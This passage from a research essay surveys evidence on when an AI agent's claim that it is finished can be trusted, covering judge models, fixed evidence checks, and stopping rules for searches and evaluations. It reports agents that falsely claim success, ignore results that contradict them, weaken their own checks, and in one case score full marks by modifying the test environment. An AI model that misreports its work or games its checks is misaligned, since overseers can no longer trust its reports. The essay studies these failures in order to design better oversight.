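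Park and Choi then gave the same checkers a task whose success was visible in the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now made no errors, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting every one that didn't. When the agent's own report decided, half the accepted changes still achieved nothing, though here they were harmless extras. This is the strongest part of the experiment because the same judge failed on the earlier task and succeeded on this one, and the main difference was whether it could see what counted as success.

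### How much a small pilot can show

The simulator's zero in the table is true by definition, since that checker accepted only changes that the simulator scored as gains. The comparison was also uneven, because the judge had to predict how an invented formula would score each edit, while the simulator applied the formula. With other weights, for example if testimonials had attracted visitors, the judge's error rate would have changed. Park and Choi reply that real websites surprise experts too, and cite reports that about two-thirds of ideas fail to help when companies test them. Those reports make the direction of the result believable, but the size of the gap depends on this simulator's formula.

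They also changed a definition after registering their plan. The original counted an accepted change as a mirage only if it had exactly no effect, and by that standard all three checkers would have scored zero on the main task. The new definition also counts changes that made things worse, which is more sensible, and they report both versions. The pilot used one agent model and one judge model.

Sign-ups on a live website vary from week to week, so a rule that accepts any rise would accept some changes that didn't cause it. The simulator avoids this problem, but a loop that checked a live site often would need something like a clinical trial's stopping boundary.

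### A different prompt or a fresh context

Changing only the prompt appears to improve a judge's accuracy little. Advani tested whether five models, with five prompts each, could distinguish customer-service agents' false claims of success from real successes. One prompt had the judge work through a checklist, and another left out everything the agent had said. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge was given the full specification of the task. The judges tended to accept an agent's claim of success when its closing message was confident.

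Lack of evidence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the conversations contained signs of failure that the judges did not use. A simple program that counted words and phrases, trained on conversations with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Rajasekaran's experience is compatible with this, since he improved his evaluator by comparing its verdicts with his own as well as by telling it to be strict.

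*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, and had Claude look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent and one in a new session 28.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7, clearly worse than the new session. So a fresh context matters most when a loop reviews the same work repeatedly, as the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues also suggested. However, the reviewer in Song's new session also did not see the original request, so the context was not the only thing that changed.

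### A different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 scored 32 percent on the same material, not significantly better than Claude in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, scored 24 percent when it saw the original request, lower than Claude scored when reviewing its own work.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But on the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the benefit may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

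A different model may also be less likely to reject correct work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reviewing its own answers caught the most errors but also rejected 35 percent of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family, and only the outside reviewer improved accuracy significantly. Self-review did little damage, mainly because the agent left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. The agent's revisions made the other three wrong.

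For a loop about to stop, the dangerous case is that both models accept the same wrong result. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two false acceptance rates and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors,

P(both accept invalid work) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of invalid work. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4 percent of it. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, which would raise the share accepted by both to 9.8 percent. The correlation between models from different families was 0.26, which would make the share 8.2 percent. Using two models from the same family but cutting each one's false acceptance rate to 15 percent would lower the share further,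 to 6.8 percent.

Their measurements on 15 open models agree with this arithmetic. Choosing two models from different families lowered the rate at which both accepted the same false statement from 9.8 to 8.9 percent by one method, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent by another. These figures come from the models' internal activity rather than their written answers, and the models judged fixed statements rather than each other's work. Still, choosing a more accurate judge probably helps more than choosing one that is merely different. The benefit of variety may also be shrinking, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the highest correlations among accurate models and among models from the same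 developer.

### Different evidence

Access to evidence has the clearest effect of any difference that researchers have tested. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, had models judge 516 attempts at tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. Some judges read only a record of the attempt. Others could also search the web or inspect the files, database or document that the attempt had left behind. The same model scored much better with this access:

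| Judge | F1 from the record alone | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

With tools, DeepSeek beat every model that judged without them, including Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. More thinking was not a reliable substitute for tools. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 76.0 at its medium reasoning setting and 73.8 at its highest. The gain from tools also depended on the task. GPT-5 mini's score rose by 31 points for PowerPoint files, where a record of clicks reveals little about the finished slides, but by less than two for one type of database task.

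This fits the two tasks in Park and Choi's experiment. A judge that reads only the conversation can be good enough when the conversation contains the proof, such as the output of the right tests. Sean Brownell of Sprinklr made a similar distinction, telling VentureBeat that Claude Code's loop works best for jobs like migrations and broken test suites, and that a person should decide where the work needs design judgment. When success depends on something outside the conversation, the judge needs its own way to check it. Even then it can be wrong, as the scores in the table show, so access to evidence doesn't justify letting the judge make the final decision on costly or irreversible work.

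### Different incentives

None of these experiments varied the judge's incentives. A model has no financial stake in the work it reviews, but its training may have rewarded generous verdicts, and some models favour their own work. Rajasekaran's evaluator, which found faults and then excused them, might have had such a bias or simply judged badly. The person running the loop also has incentives. Whoever wants the work finished usually chooses the judge and writes its prompt, and can soften that prompt until the work passes. A trial's sponsor similarly appoints the committee that will advise it.

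A data monitoring committee's strength is that it sees results the sponsor cannot see. A judge that reads only the agent's account sees only what the agent has already seen and chosen to show it. The nearest counterpart to the committee in these experiments is the simulator that Park and Choi put beyond the agent's reach. They also tried having it tell the agent only whether it had accepted a change, without the numbers, as a committee often does. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers, so in three short runs the agent did only slightly worse without them.

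## Can fixed checks on recorded evidence decide instead of a judge?

Park and Choi's simulator could decide which website changes to accept because success was a single number that it calculated itself. Few tasks have such a number, but for many, someone can specify what a finished answer must contain and what evidence must support it. A program can then compare the agent's answer with a record of what the agent's tools returned, so no model has to judge whether the work looks finished.

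### How Evidence-Carrying Termination works

Liu built a system of this kind, called Evidence-Carrying Termination, in August 2026. It relies on three documents.

Somebody other than the agent writes the **requirements** before the run, much as a trial's charter sets its criteria before the first look at the data. The requirements list the answers the task needs, the entity and dates each answer must concern, how many pieces of evidence each answer needs, and which calculations the agent may use. During the run, trusted software enters each tool result in a **ledger** as a receipt, which records the call that produced the result, whether the call succeeded, what the result covers, and the value returned. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a **certificate**. Each claim gives a value, cites the receipts behind it, and names the calculation that derives the value from them.

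A fixed program then checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, using digests, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the contents
2. every required answer is present, with no forbidden extras
3. every cited receipt exists and records a successful, validated call
4. the receipts cover the right entity and dates, in the right number
5. the requirements allow the calculation that the claim names
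6. repeating that calculation on the receipts gives the claimed value, within a set tolerance.

The program returns "complete" if every check passes. If any check fails or the program crashes, it returns "continue", usually with a code for the reason. The agent can choose only from a short list of calculations, such as copying a value, adding or sorting, so the program can always repeat them.

In an invented example, an agent must find how many people worked in the Leeds office in June 2026. The answer must be one number, copied unchanged from one receipt for that office and month. The agent queries the staff database and gets a receipt showing 212. Its certificate gives 212 as the answer and cites the receipt. The program returns "complete" because the receipt is valid, covers the right office and month, and shows the same number as the certificate.

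Suppose the agent queries the Bristol office by mistake, gets 187, and claims 187 for Leeds. The cited receipt exists, the call succeeded, and copying its value gives 187. But the receipt is for Bristol and the requirements specify Leeds, so the fourth check fails and the program returns "continue". The program would refuse the certificate even if both offices employed 212 people, because the number would be correct for Leeds but the evidence would still be about Bristol.

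### Results on planted faults

Liu first tested the program on fixed records of 48 synthetic tasks. Each task had one sound version and eight faulty ones, with faults such as a missing answer, an altered value or a citation of a receipt that did not exist. On the 36 tasks that Liu had kept out of development, the results were:

| Checker | Faulty cases accepted, out of 288 | Sound cases not accepted, out of 36 |
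|---|---|---|
| The agent's own "done" signal | 252 | 0 |
| Termination critic | 252 | 0 |
| Comparison with the known correct answer | 144 | 0 |
| Model reading the full trace | 56 | 18 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 |

The termination critic comes from existing agent software. In this test, shortcuts in its code decided every case before it called a model, so it did no better than the agent's own signal. The gap between 252 and 0 is mostly evidence against those shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the full trace, is a fairer comparison. It had a false acceptance rate of 19 percent and a false rejection rate of 50 percent.

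Even a checker that knew the correct answers accepted half the faulty cases, presumably those where the answer was right but the evidence did not support it. A user might not mind this in a single case, but an agent that answers correctly without evidence is right only by luck.

The perfect score is less impressive because Liu designed the faults to match the obligations that the program enforces. When Liu removed the check that repeats the calculation, all 36 cases with an altered value passed, and when Liu removed the check for missing answers, all 36 cases with a missing answer passed. The test confirms that the checks work, but it does not measure how often agents make mistakes that no check covers.

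### Results in a running loop

The second study put the program in charge of live loops. Each of 22 new tasks in the main analysis began either with all the evidence in place or with some of it missing but obtainable, and ran three times from each start. The agent had up to four decisions and three more tool calls. The "controller" in the table is the termination critic together with the software around it, which allows one attempt at recovery when the agent is stuck:

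| Who could end the loop | Premature stops, out of 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions, out of 132 runs | Complete starts wrongly told to continue, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Model reading the full trace | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The difference between 97 and 92 supported completions is small enough to be chance, but it makes it unlikely that the stricter rule prevented many good results. The figures also imply that, of the runs with missing evidence, 26 ended with a supported answer and 40 stopped too early under the controller, while 31 ended with a supported answer and 35 did not finish under Evidence-Carrying Termination. Most of the premature stops it prevented therefore became unfinished runs rather than correct answers. That is still an improvement, because a user can recognize an unfinished run more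 easily than a confident answer that lacks support.

Runs with the program took on average 0.90 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than runs with the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Liu also included three kinds of fault that the first study had not used. The program made no premature stops in 18 runs with these faults, while the controller made six. This result is encouraging, but the new faults still broke the written requirements.

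### The same idea on a live service

Synthetic tools return clean results immediately, but real systems often don't. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested fixed conditions on a live service that stores files at several independent sites. In one task, the agent had to copy a file to a named site. An operator specified in advance that the number of bytes at that site had to equal the file's expected size within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session checked this condition every three seconds.

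In the first 56 runs of the task, the program did not control the loop. The agents failed to meet the condition in 23 runs and reported success in 21 of those. In 20 of the 21, they had looked at some result before reporting, but had ignored it, read the wrong figure, or seen the file arrive after the deadline. A model reading the transcripts accepted none of the 23 failures, but also did not accept 20 of the 33 successes.

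When the program controlled completion, it accepted 109 of 112 runs and ended the other three as unverified. Half of the 112 runs had an artificial delay. Later observations contradicted none of the 109 acceptances. Many runs succeeded only because the program responded to a failed check by waiting or by sending the agent back. For example, some agents had given a site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal code, and the service had accepted the request but moved nothing. For the two models with billing records, this arrangement added 5 to 17 percent to the model's cost.

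Those later observations tested the same condition, so they could not show whether it was too weak. A file of the right length with the wrong contents would have passed. Orzechowski and colleagues write that the guarantee "extends only as far as its predicate", meaning the condition the operator wrote.

Written conditions also help the agent do the work. When agents received the exact condition and deadline, failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, though the agents still reported six of those eight failures as complete.

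### Deciding when an investigation has enough evidence

In a lookup task, a receipt either supports the answer or doesn't. An investigation usually involves weighing several explanations, and it is hard to know when one of them is likely enough. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem in the triage of security alerts, where an analyst must decide whether an alert reflects an attack, a misconfiguration or something harmless. It uses older open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, because many organisations will not send security data to an outside company.

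HESP is a program that surrounds the model and separates two decisions: what to investigate next, and when to conclude. It keeps a probability for each possible cause, starting with all of them equal. After each query it updates them with Bayes' rule, using a table of how likely each result is under each cause. Liu and Wang made the table by running every query on cases with known causes and counting the results. To choose the next query, HESP calculates how much each one should reduce uncertainty,

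expected gain = H(now) − average H(after the result),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the causes. It divides the gain by the query's cost and runs the query with the highest ratio. It may conclude when one cause has a probability of at least 0.8 and a current observation supports that cause. An observation stops being current if the incident changes.

In one case, an alert reported a surge of failed logins and web errors. There were nine candidate causes, each with a probability of 0.111. The first query found ordinary traffic sources, which left four leading causes at 0.238 each. The second found ordinary web requests, which left three at 0.327 each. The third found that an administration panel was open to the public without a password, which raised the probability of that cause to 0.966, and HESP concluded. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had proposed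 reading the login records all three times.

A separate verifier, which the model could not access, then scored the verdict. To pass, the verdict had to name the correct cause and cite at least one observation that only this cause produces. Because the verifier must be given the true cause, it can score verdicts in an experiment but could not approve them for a real security team.

The table shows the percentage of 72 runs that ended with a verified verdict. Where HESP could conclude, the model could still do so first:

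| Who chose the queries | Who could conclude | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 8 | 90 | 86 | 0 | 89 |
| Model | Model or HESP | 69 | 82 | 83 | 86 | 89 |
| HESP | Model | 93 | 100 | 92 | 0 | 100 |
| HESP | Model or HESP | 92 | 92 | 88 | 92 | 92 |

Llama 8B never chose to conclude when the decision was left to it. In an earlier study, it chose another query in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when one cause had a probability above 0.999 and, according to its instructions, no permitted query remained. In the case of the open panel, it received the decisive result at the third query and continued until its budget ran out. A stopping rule outside the model fixed this, which better queries could not do.

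The strongest results came when HESP chose the queries and the model decided when to stop. Qwen 32B and Llama 70B reached 100 percent this way, compared with 92 percent when HESP could also conclude. In the remaining cases, HESP had correctly identified one type of attack by ruling out the alternatives, but the verifier rejected these verdicts because it required direct confirmation. The two models had continued until they found that confirmation, using two to four times as many queries. This is an advantage if a security team needs direct evidence, but Liu and Wang note that HESP's own rule could also require it.

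A script with no language model, using HESP's queries and stopping rule, also scored 92 percent. That is a strong result for fixed rules, but it is partly due to how orderly the test was. The test had 24 scenarios and a given list of causes, and the same software generated the test cases and the cases used to build the probability tables. Liu and Wang examined three public security datasets and found none suitable for a test on real data. When the models wrote the probability tables themselves, verified verdicts fell to between 7 and 38 percent.

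### What happens when a requirement is missing

A fixed check can catch every defect its rules cover and still accept work that is wrong in other ways. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests a program that decides whether agents have correctly reconfigured a computer network. The program checks where each piece of evidence came from and whether it is still current. It rejected all 27 sets of evidence that were out of date, substituted or from the wrong device, while a judge that looked only at the content accepted all 27. Four kinds of defect that the program's rules did not cover were then planted in 24 sets of evidence. The program accepted all 24, and so did two AI models that reviewed them. A checker written for those four kinds of defect caught every one.

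Adding a model as a second check had no benefit in that test. A rule is the better way to catch a defect that someone can describe precisely, but someone has to think of the defect first.

In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) removed a requirement from the formal specifications of 16 small programming tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5 write three programs for each. A proof checker confirmed that 42 of the 48 programs met the weakened specification, but only 14 met the full one. When the model received the full specification, 44 of 48 programs met it, so the model could usually satisfy the missing requirement when told about it.

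A check can also cover a requirement but test the wrong event. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to the web framework Django that was meant to make a "flush" command push waiting text to its destination. A model instead made every write flush and left the command broken. The official test wrote some text, called the command, wrote more text, and then checked only whether any flush had occurred, so the faulty patch passed.

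### Who writes the requirements and keeps the record

With fixed checks, the working agent no longer decides when to stop, but much of that authority passes to whoever writes the requirements. Having a model write them is cheaper but can bring back the original problem. In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), models turned a user's goal into executable checks. One weak model changed the file name "hello.py" to "hellopy.py" and reduced a list of five kinds of dangerous file path to a single test that one line of code could satisfy. The agent then passed these checks without cheating and reported success, although the work was wrong.

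Deng added an audit that compares the checks with the wording of the goal. On a set of real software repairs, the rate of false claims of completion was 0.67 percent with the audit, compared with 33.7 percent for a similar system without enforced checks. But the agents solved none of the repairs, and 99.3 percent of runs stalled. Across all the tasks in the study, the audit caused 93 percent of the stalls before the agent had done anything. The low rate of false claims is therefore weak evidence that the checks can tell good work from bad, because the system rarely let work begin.

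Experts also find good checks hard to write. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. Checks written by AI models had the same weakness in the paper's experiments, rejecting correct work more often than they accepted wrong work.

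The record needs protection too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 percent on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify. Liu acknowledges that the digests in Evidence-Carrying Termination show whether anyone has altered the ledger, but not whether the software recorded the truth. The agent should therefore be unable to write to the ledger, and someone should test the recording software as carefully as the checks.

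### Work that has no such specification

Some requirements cannot become fixed checks. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecHarness, a system that extracts requirements from the instructions an agent receives. A requirement can block completion only if it is mandatory, comes from the instructions, and has a reliable test. Ambiguous, subjective or untestable requirements remain as advice. On 87 tasks, the average success rate of seven models rose from 61.1 to 73.1 percent with SpecHarness, which also gave agents feedback and let them make repairs. But in 12.8 percent of runs, it still accepted work that failed the benchmark's own tests.

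Fixed checks on recorded evidence cannot establish whether an essay is persuasive, a design suits its users, or a research question is worth asking. For other work, such as a forecast or a claim that new code will be easy to maintain, the evidence does not exist yet. A program can confirm that a business report copied its sales figures correctly, but not that the report draws a sensible conclusion from them.

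Somebody may also have to use judgment before the checks begin. HESP received labels such as "normal" or "exposed", whereas a real log contains raw text that somebody has to interpret. Liu and Wang describe a recorded attack in which a scheduled task had a name and location that looked like part of Windows. It stood out because a person's account had created it, while machine accounts had created the 17 comparable tasks. A fixed rule could easily check for that difference, but only after somebody had recognised that it mattered.

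## How can anyone tell what a search or review has missed?

Receipts like those in Liu's system can show that each item in an agent's answer is genuine, but not that the list is complete. Completeness matters when the task is to find every security flaw in a program or every study of a drug. Agents and people often end such searches when they find nothing new, but this is weak evidence that nothing is left, because they may have kept looking in the same places or given up early.

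Language models tend to stop searching too early. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, reports that models that almost always find a single flaw in a file miss a growing share as the number of flaws rises. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94 percent of the flaws in C files with one flaw, but only 46 percent in files with nine. Almost everything it reported was a real flaw, so a reader could not have told from its reports that more than half were missing. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and current ones may search for longer.

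Searches through documents can also stall and then recover. In many reviews of scientific literature, software ranks unread papers by likely relevance, and people read from the top. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated this process on 81 real collections and often saw stretches with no relevant papers before more appeared. Rules that stop after a fixed run of irrelevant papers ended the search with, on average, only 34 percent of the relevant ones found.

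### Sampling the unread remainder

How much a search has missed can only be estimated, and the most direct way to do that is to read a random sample of what it left out. Lawyers do this when they search company files for evidence, and researchers do it in systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question.

Suppose a search has found 400 relevant documents and left 10,000 unread. A reader checks 300 of the unread ones, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the unread documents were relevant, the chance of this would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is 1 percent. The reader can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 100 relevant documents remain. **Recall**, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, is then at least

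400 / (400 + 100) = 80%.

One relevant document in the sample would have lowered this figure to about 72 percent.

The same clean sample means much less when relevant documents are rare. If the search had found only 40, recall could be as low as 29 percent. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives an example from a real collection, in which a simulated search had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers and 5,029 papers were still unread. Confirming recall of 95 percent would require ruling out three or more relevant papers among those 5,029, which would take a clean random sample of about 3,200.

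Finding out how much a search missed requires reading some of the documents it did not return, unless one makes extra assumptions. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that judgments about the returned documents cannot put a limit on how many relevant documents the search missed. Two collections could differ only in their unread documents, which are all irrelevant in one and all relevant in the other. Someone who reads only what the search returned would see the same thing in both.

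The arithmetic also depends on the reader of the sample judging relevance correctly, and readers often disagree. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test of a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection and judged 73 relevant. The tool had found 64 of these, or 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 78 to 94 percent). But contract lawyers who read the same collection rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert thought relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the lawyers accepted. The tool's measured recall might therefore have been quite different if someone else had read the sample.

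### Stopping rules for systematic reviews

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen turned the sampling argument into a stopping rule. Reviewers choose a target, such as 95 percent recall, and work out the smallest number of relevant papers that must remain unread if they haven't reached that target. They then calculate the chance that, with that many remaining, a random sample of the unread papers would contain as few relevant ones as theirs did. When that chance drops below 5 percent, they may stop.

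In tests on 21 collections, this rule missed its target in 3.3 percent of runs and saved 15 percent of the reading. A rule of stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41 percent but missed the same target in 39 percent of runs. The sampling rule repeats its test after every paper, which raises the same problem as repeated looks at a trial. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen concede that they did not formally correct for this.

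Repke and colleagues later compared a rule of this kind with 14 others. The table gives some of their results for a target of 95 percent:

| Basis of the stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% |
| Curve fitted to the rate of finds | 23% | 84% |
| Total estimated from a first random sample | 51% | 89% |
| Total estimated from the software's relevance scores | 91% | 24% |
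| Fixed run of irrelevant papers | No target set | 34% |

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only one of the 15 that never missed a target, though Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison. The test was cautious. After recall had actually reached 95 percent, it still required reading an average of 34 percent of the remaining papers. That extra reading seems justified for a review that will guide medical treatment.

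Language models now do some of the screening, with mixed results. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), Qwen 3.6 Plus missed 52 percent of the relevant studies. For the review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a model rejected 2,067 of 2,245 papers. Two people then checked all 178 papers it had kept and a random 207 of those it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts, and found one wrong rejection. The review reports recall of 99.1 percent, but that figure covers only the papers they checked and leaves out the other 1,860 rejected papers.

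That figure is correct only if the one miss found by checking a tenth of the rejected papers was the only miss among all of them. The same review estimates that the 1,860 unchecked papers contain about nine more relevant ones, and possibly as many as 50. The model's recall would then be about 92 percent, or 69 percent at worst.

Even a good sample can only show what was missed among items that somebody has collected. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 rejected papers and restored seven. The estimated recall was 98.6 percent, but only among papers that the database searches had returned. It is even harder to tell what a search for bugs has missed, because there is no collection of unfound bugs to sample.

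### Estimating the total from overlap

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two reviewers inspect the same program. One finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If that reviewer also finds half of all defects, then

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

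Together they found 25 defects, so about 5 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If they had found 8 defects in common, the estimate would be 10 or 11 remaining, and if they had found 12 in common, it would be only 2.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to judge inspections since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a capture, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for usable estimates, which many teams would find expensive.

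Capture-recapture uses only the defects that reviewers found, so it has to assume that a defect one reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the second reviewer to find. This assumption is likely to be false for two copies of the same AI model. Suppose a program has 50 defects and the model cannot recognise 25 of them. Each copy finds 20 of the other 25, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is (20 × 20) / 16 = 25. The copies have found 24 defects between them, so only one seems to remain when 26 actually do.

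Repeated scans by one model show such blind spots. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models' findings with those of a scanner made by Snyk, a security company. Across repeated scans, Claude Opus 4.6 found everything on the scanner's list in ten of 17 categories and none of it in four others. The list is Snyk's own, so it may contain mistakes, but another copy of the model would probably have added nothing in those four categories.

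Unreliable findings can instead make the estimate too high, because low overlap suggests that many defects remain. Snyk (2026) also reports that, of 161 findings outside its list, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs. If these one-off findings are false alarms, they will inflate the estimated total, so somebody has to confirm the findings before counting the overlap.

Using different models can help find what one model misses, but models can also make the same errors. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude models wrote a set of prompts and audited them until the ninth round found nothing. As the paper acknowledges, this is evidence only of internal consistency. On a public test set with planted defects, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI had different blind spots but together found every defect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, however,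 all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

An experiment that counted agents' actions shows the effect of shared failures most clearly. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied capture-recapture to logs that had each lost some actions. Two of the logs passed through relays that failed at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions. When the estimate used only those two logs, its 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. The runs had 316 to 353 actions each, and the estimates were too low by 54 on average. Adding a different kind of record, the state in which the agent left the system, raised the number of correct intervals to 269.

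In simulations, Theodoro also found that the method could fail badly while its intervals stayed nearly as narrow as before. Because the estimate may not show this failure, people have to examine how two reviewers work to judge whether they are independent.

A team can hide known items in the material and count how many the search finds, which avoids relying on overlap. Repke and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, and it missed its target in at most 1 percent of runs. But to aim for 80 percent recall, the rule needed 15 relevant papers in advance, and finding them would have meant reading about 300 randomly chosen papers. Bugs add a further difficulty because the planted ones must be as hard to find as the real ones.

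### Stopping an AI evaluation when the score is precise enough

People who test AI models face a similar problem when they want to know a model's success rate without running every planned test. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, presents a tool called optstop that calculates, as results arrive, an interval meant to contain the true success rate with 97 percent probability. It stops the testing once the interval is narrower than a limit the tester has set, such as 5 percentage points. The tool applies one limit to repeated attempts at a single question and another to a group of questions.

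In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, optstop would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the attempts. The scores differed from the full runs' scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The nine trials had similar designs, and shorter evaluations would have fewer attempts to save.

The rule assumes that results within a group are interchangeable and that the questions come in random order. If a benchmark runs from easy to hard, the tool could stop after the easy questions and report a score that is precise but too high. Shuffling makes the questions seen so far a random sample of the whole set. Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop plugs into, does not shuffle questions by default, so testers should turn shuffling on.

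A model that has failed 100 times in a row may still succeed 3 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the unread documents. So when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit.

A narrow interval can still miss the true value. Pilditch relies on the Bayesian argument that the stopping rule does not change how the data should be interpreted, but this does not protect against a poor statistical model. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. The tool can also stop because the interval has stopped shrinking, even if it is still wide. This resembles ending a search because nothing new turns up, so testers should report how wide the interval was when the tool stopped.

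### Who draws the sample and sets the target

The searcher is well placed to propose stopping, because it knows when it has stopped finding new items, but it should not produce the estimate that justifies stopping. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent had instructions to use capture-recapture to estimate how many useful documents several overlapping sources contained. The agent named that method but instead scaled up from a small sample. It had already downloaded the document fingerprints that would have revealed the overlap, but it did not use them.

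A different reader should also judge the sample, because someone who wrongly rejected a document may well reject it again. The second reader in the vulnerability review never rechecked their own rejections.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that the search and the rule for auditing it must be fixed before anyone sees the verdicts on the sample. If the sample contains missed documents, the agent can use them to improve its search, but the improved search needs a fresh sample.

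Somebody must also limit the number of fresh samples, for the same reason trials limit repeated looks at the data. If a search has missed just over 1 percent of the remainder and never really improves, it has about a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five samples of 300. An error-spending plan like those used in trials would solve this if somebody wrote it before the first sample.

The right target for recall depends on how much harm a missed item would do, which the searcher may not know. According to Repke and colleagues, recall of 70 percent or less seems to be good enough in legal work, while systematic reviews need much more. Under the checklist in *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), teams that rely on a model's screening should set the largest acceptable loss in advance and justify it together with people who know the field. Current practice is looser. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation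 in Evidence Synthesis* found that 57 of 96 reviews in which software had excluded studies did not specify when the software was allowed to exclude them.

Some users do not need high recall. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop when the papers read so far contain enough information for a decision. In most of the reviews of diagnostic tests they examined, the conclusion remained consistent with the full evidence. The rules in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weigh the value of reading more against its cost. Both approaches make sense when the user wants a conclusion rather than a complete list, but they are less suitable for finding security flaws, because an attacker may need only one missed flaw.

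## When should the working agent be allowed to stop on its own?

Most of the evidence so far counts against letting an agent declare its own work finished, but forbidding it in every case would be expensive and sometimes pointless. Tidying the spacing in a file, for example, does not need a separate reviewer. The arguments against separating the worker from the judge are each partly right: the agent knows the task best, checkers take time and money, some reviewers almost never approve anything, and better models may need less supervision.

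### The agent knows the task best

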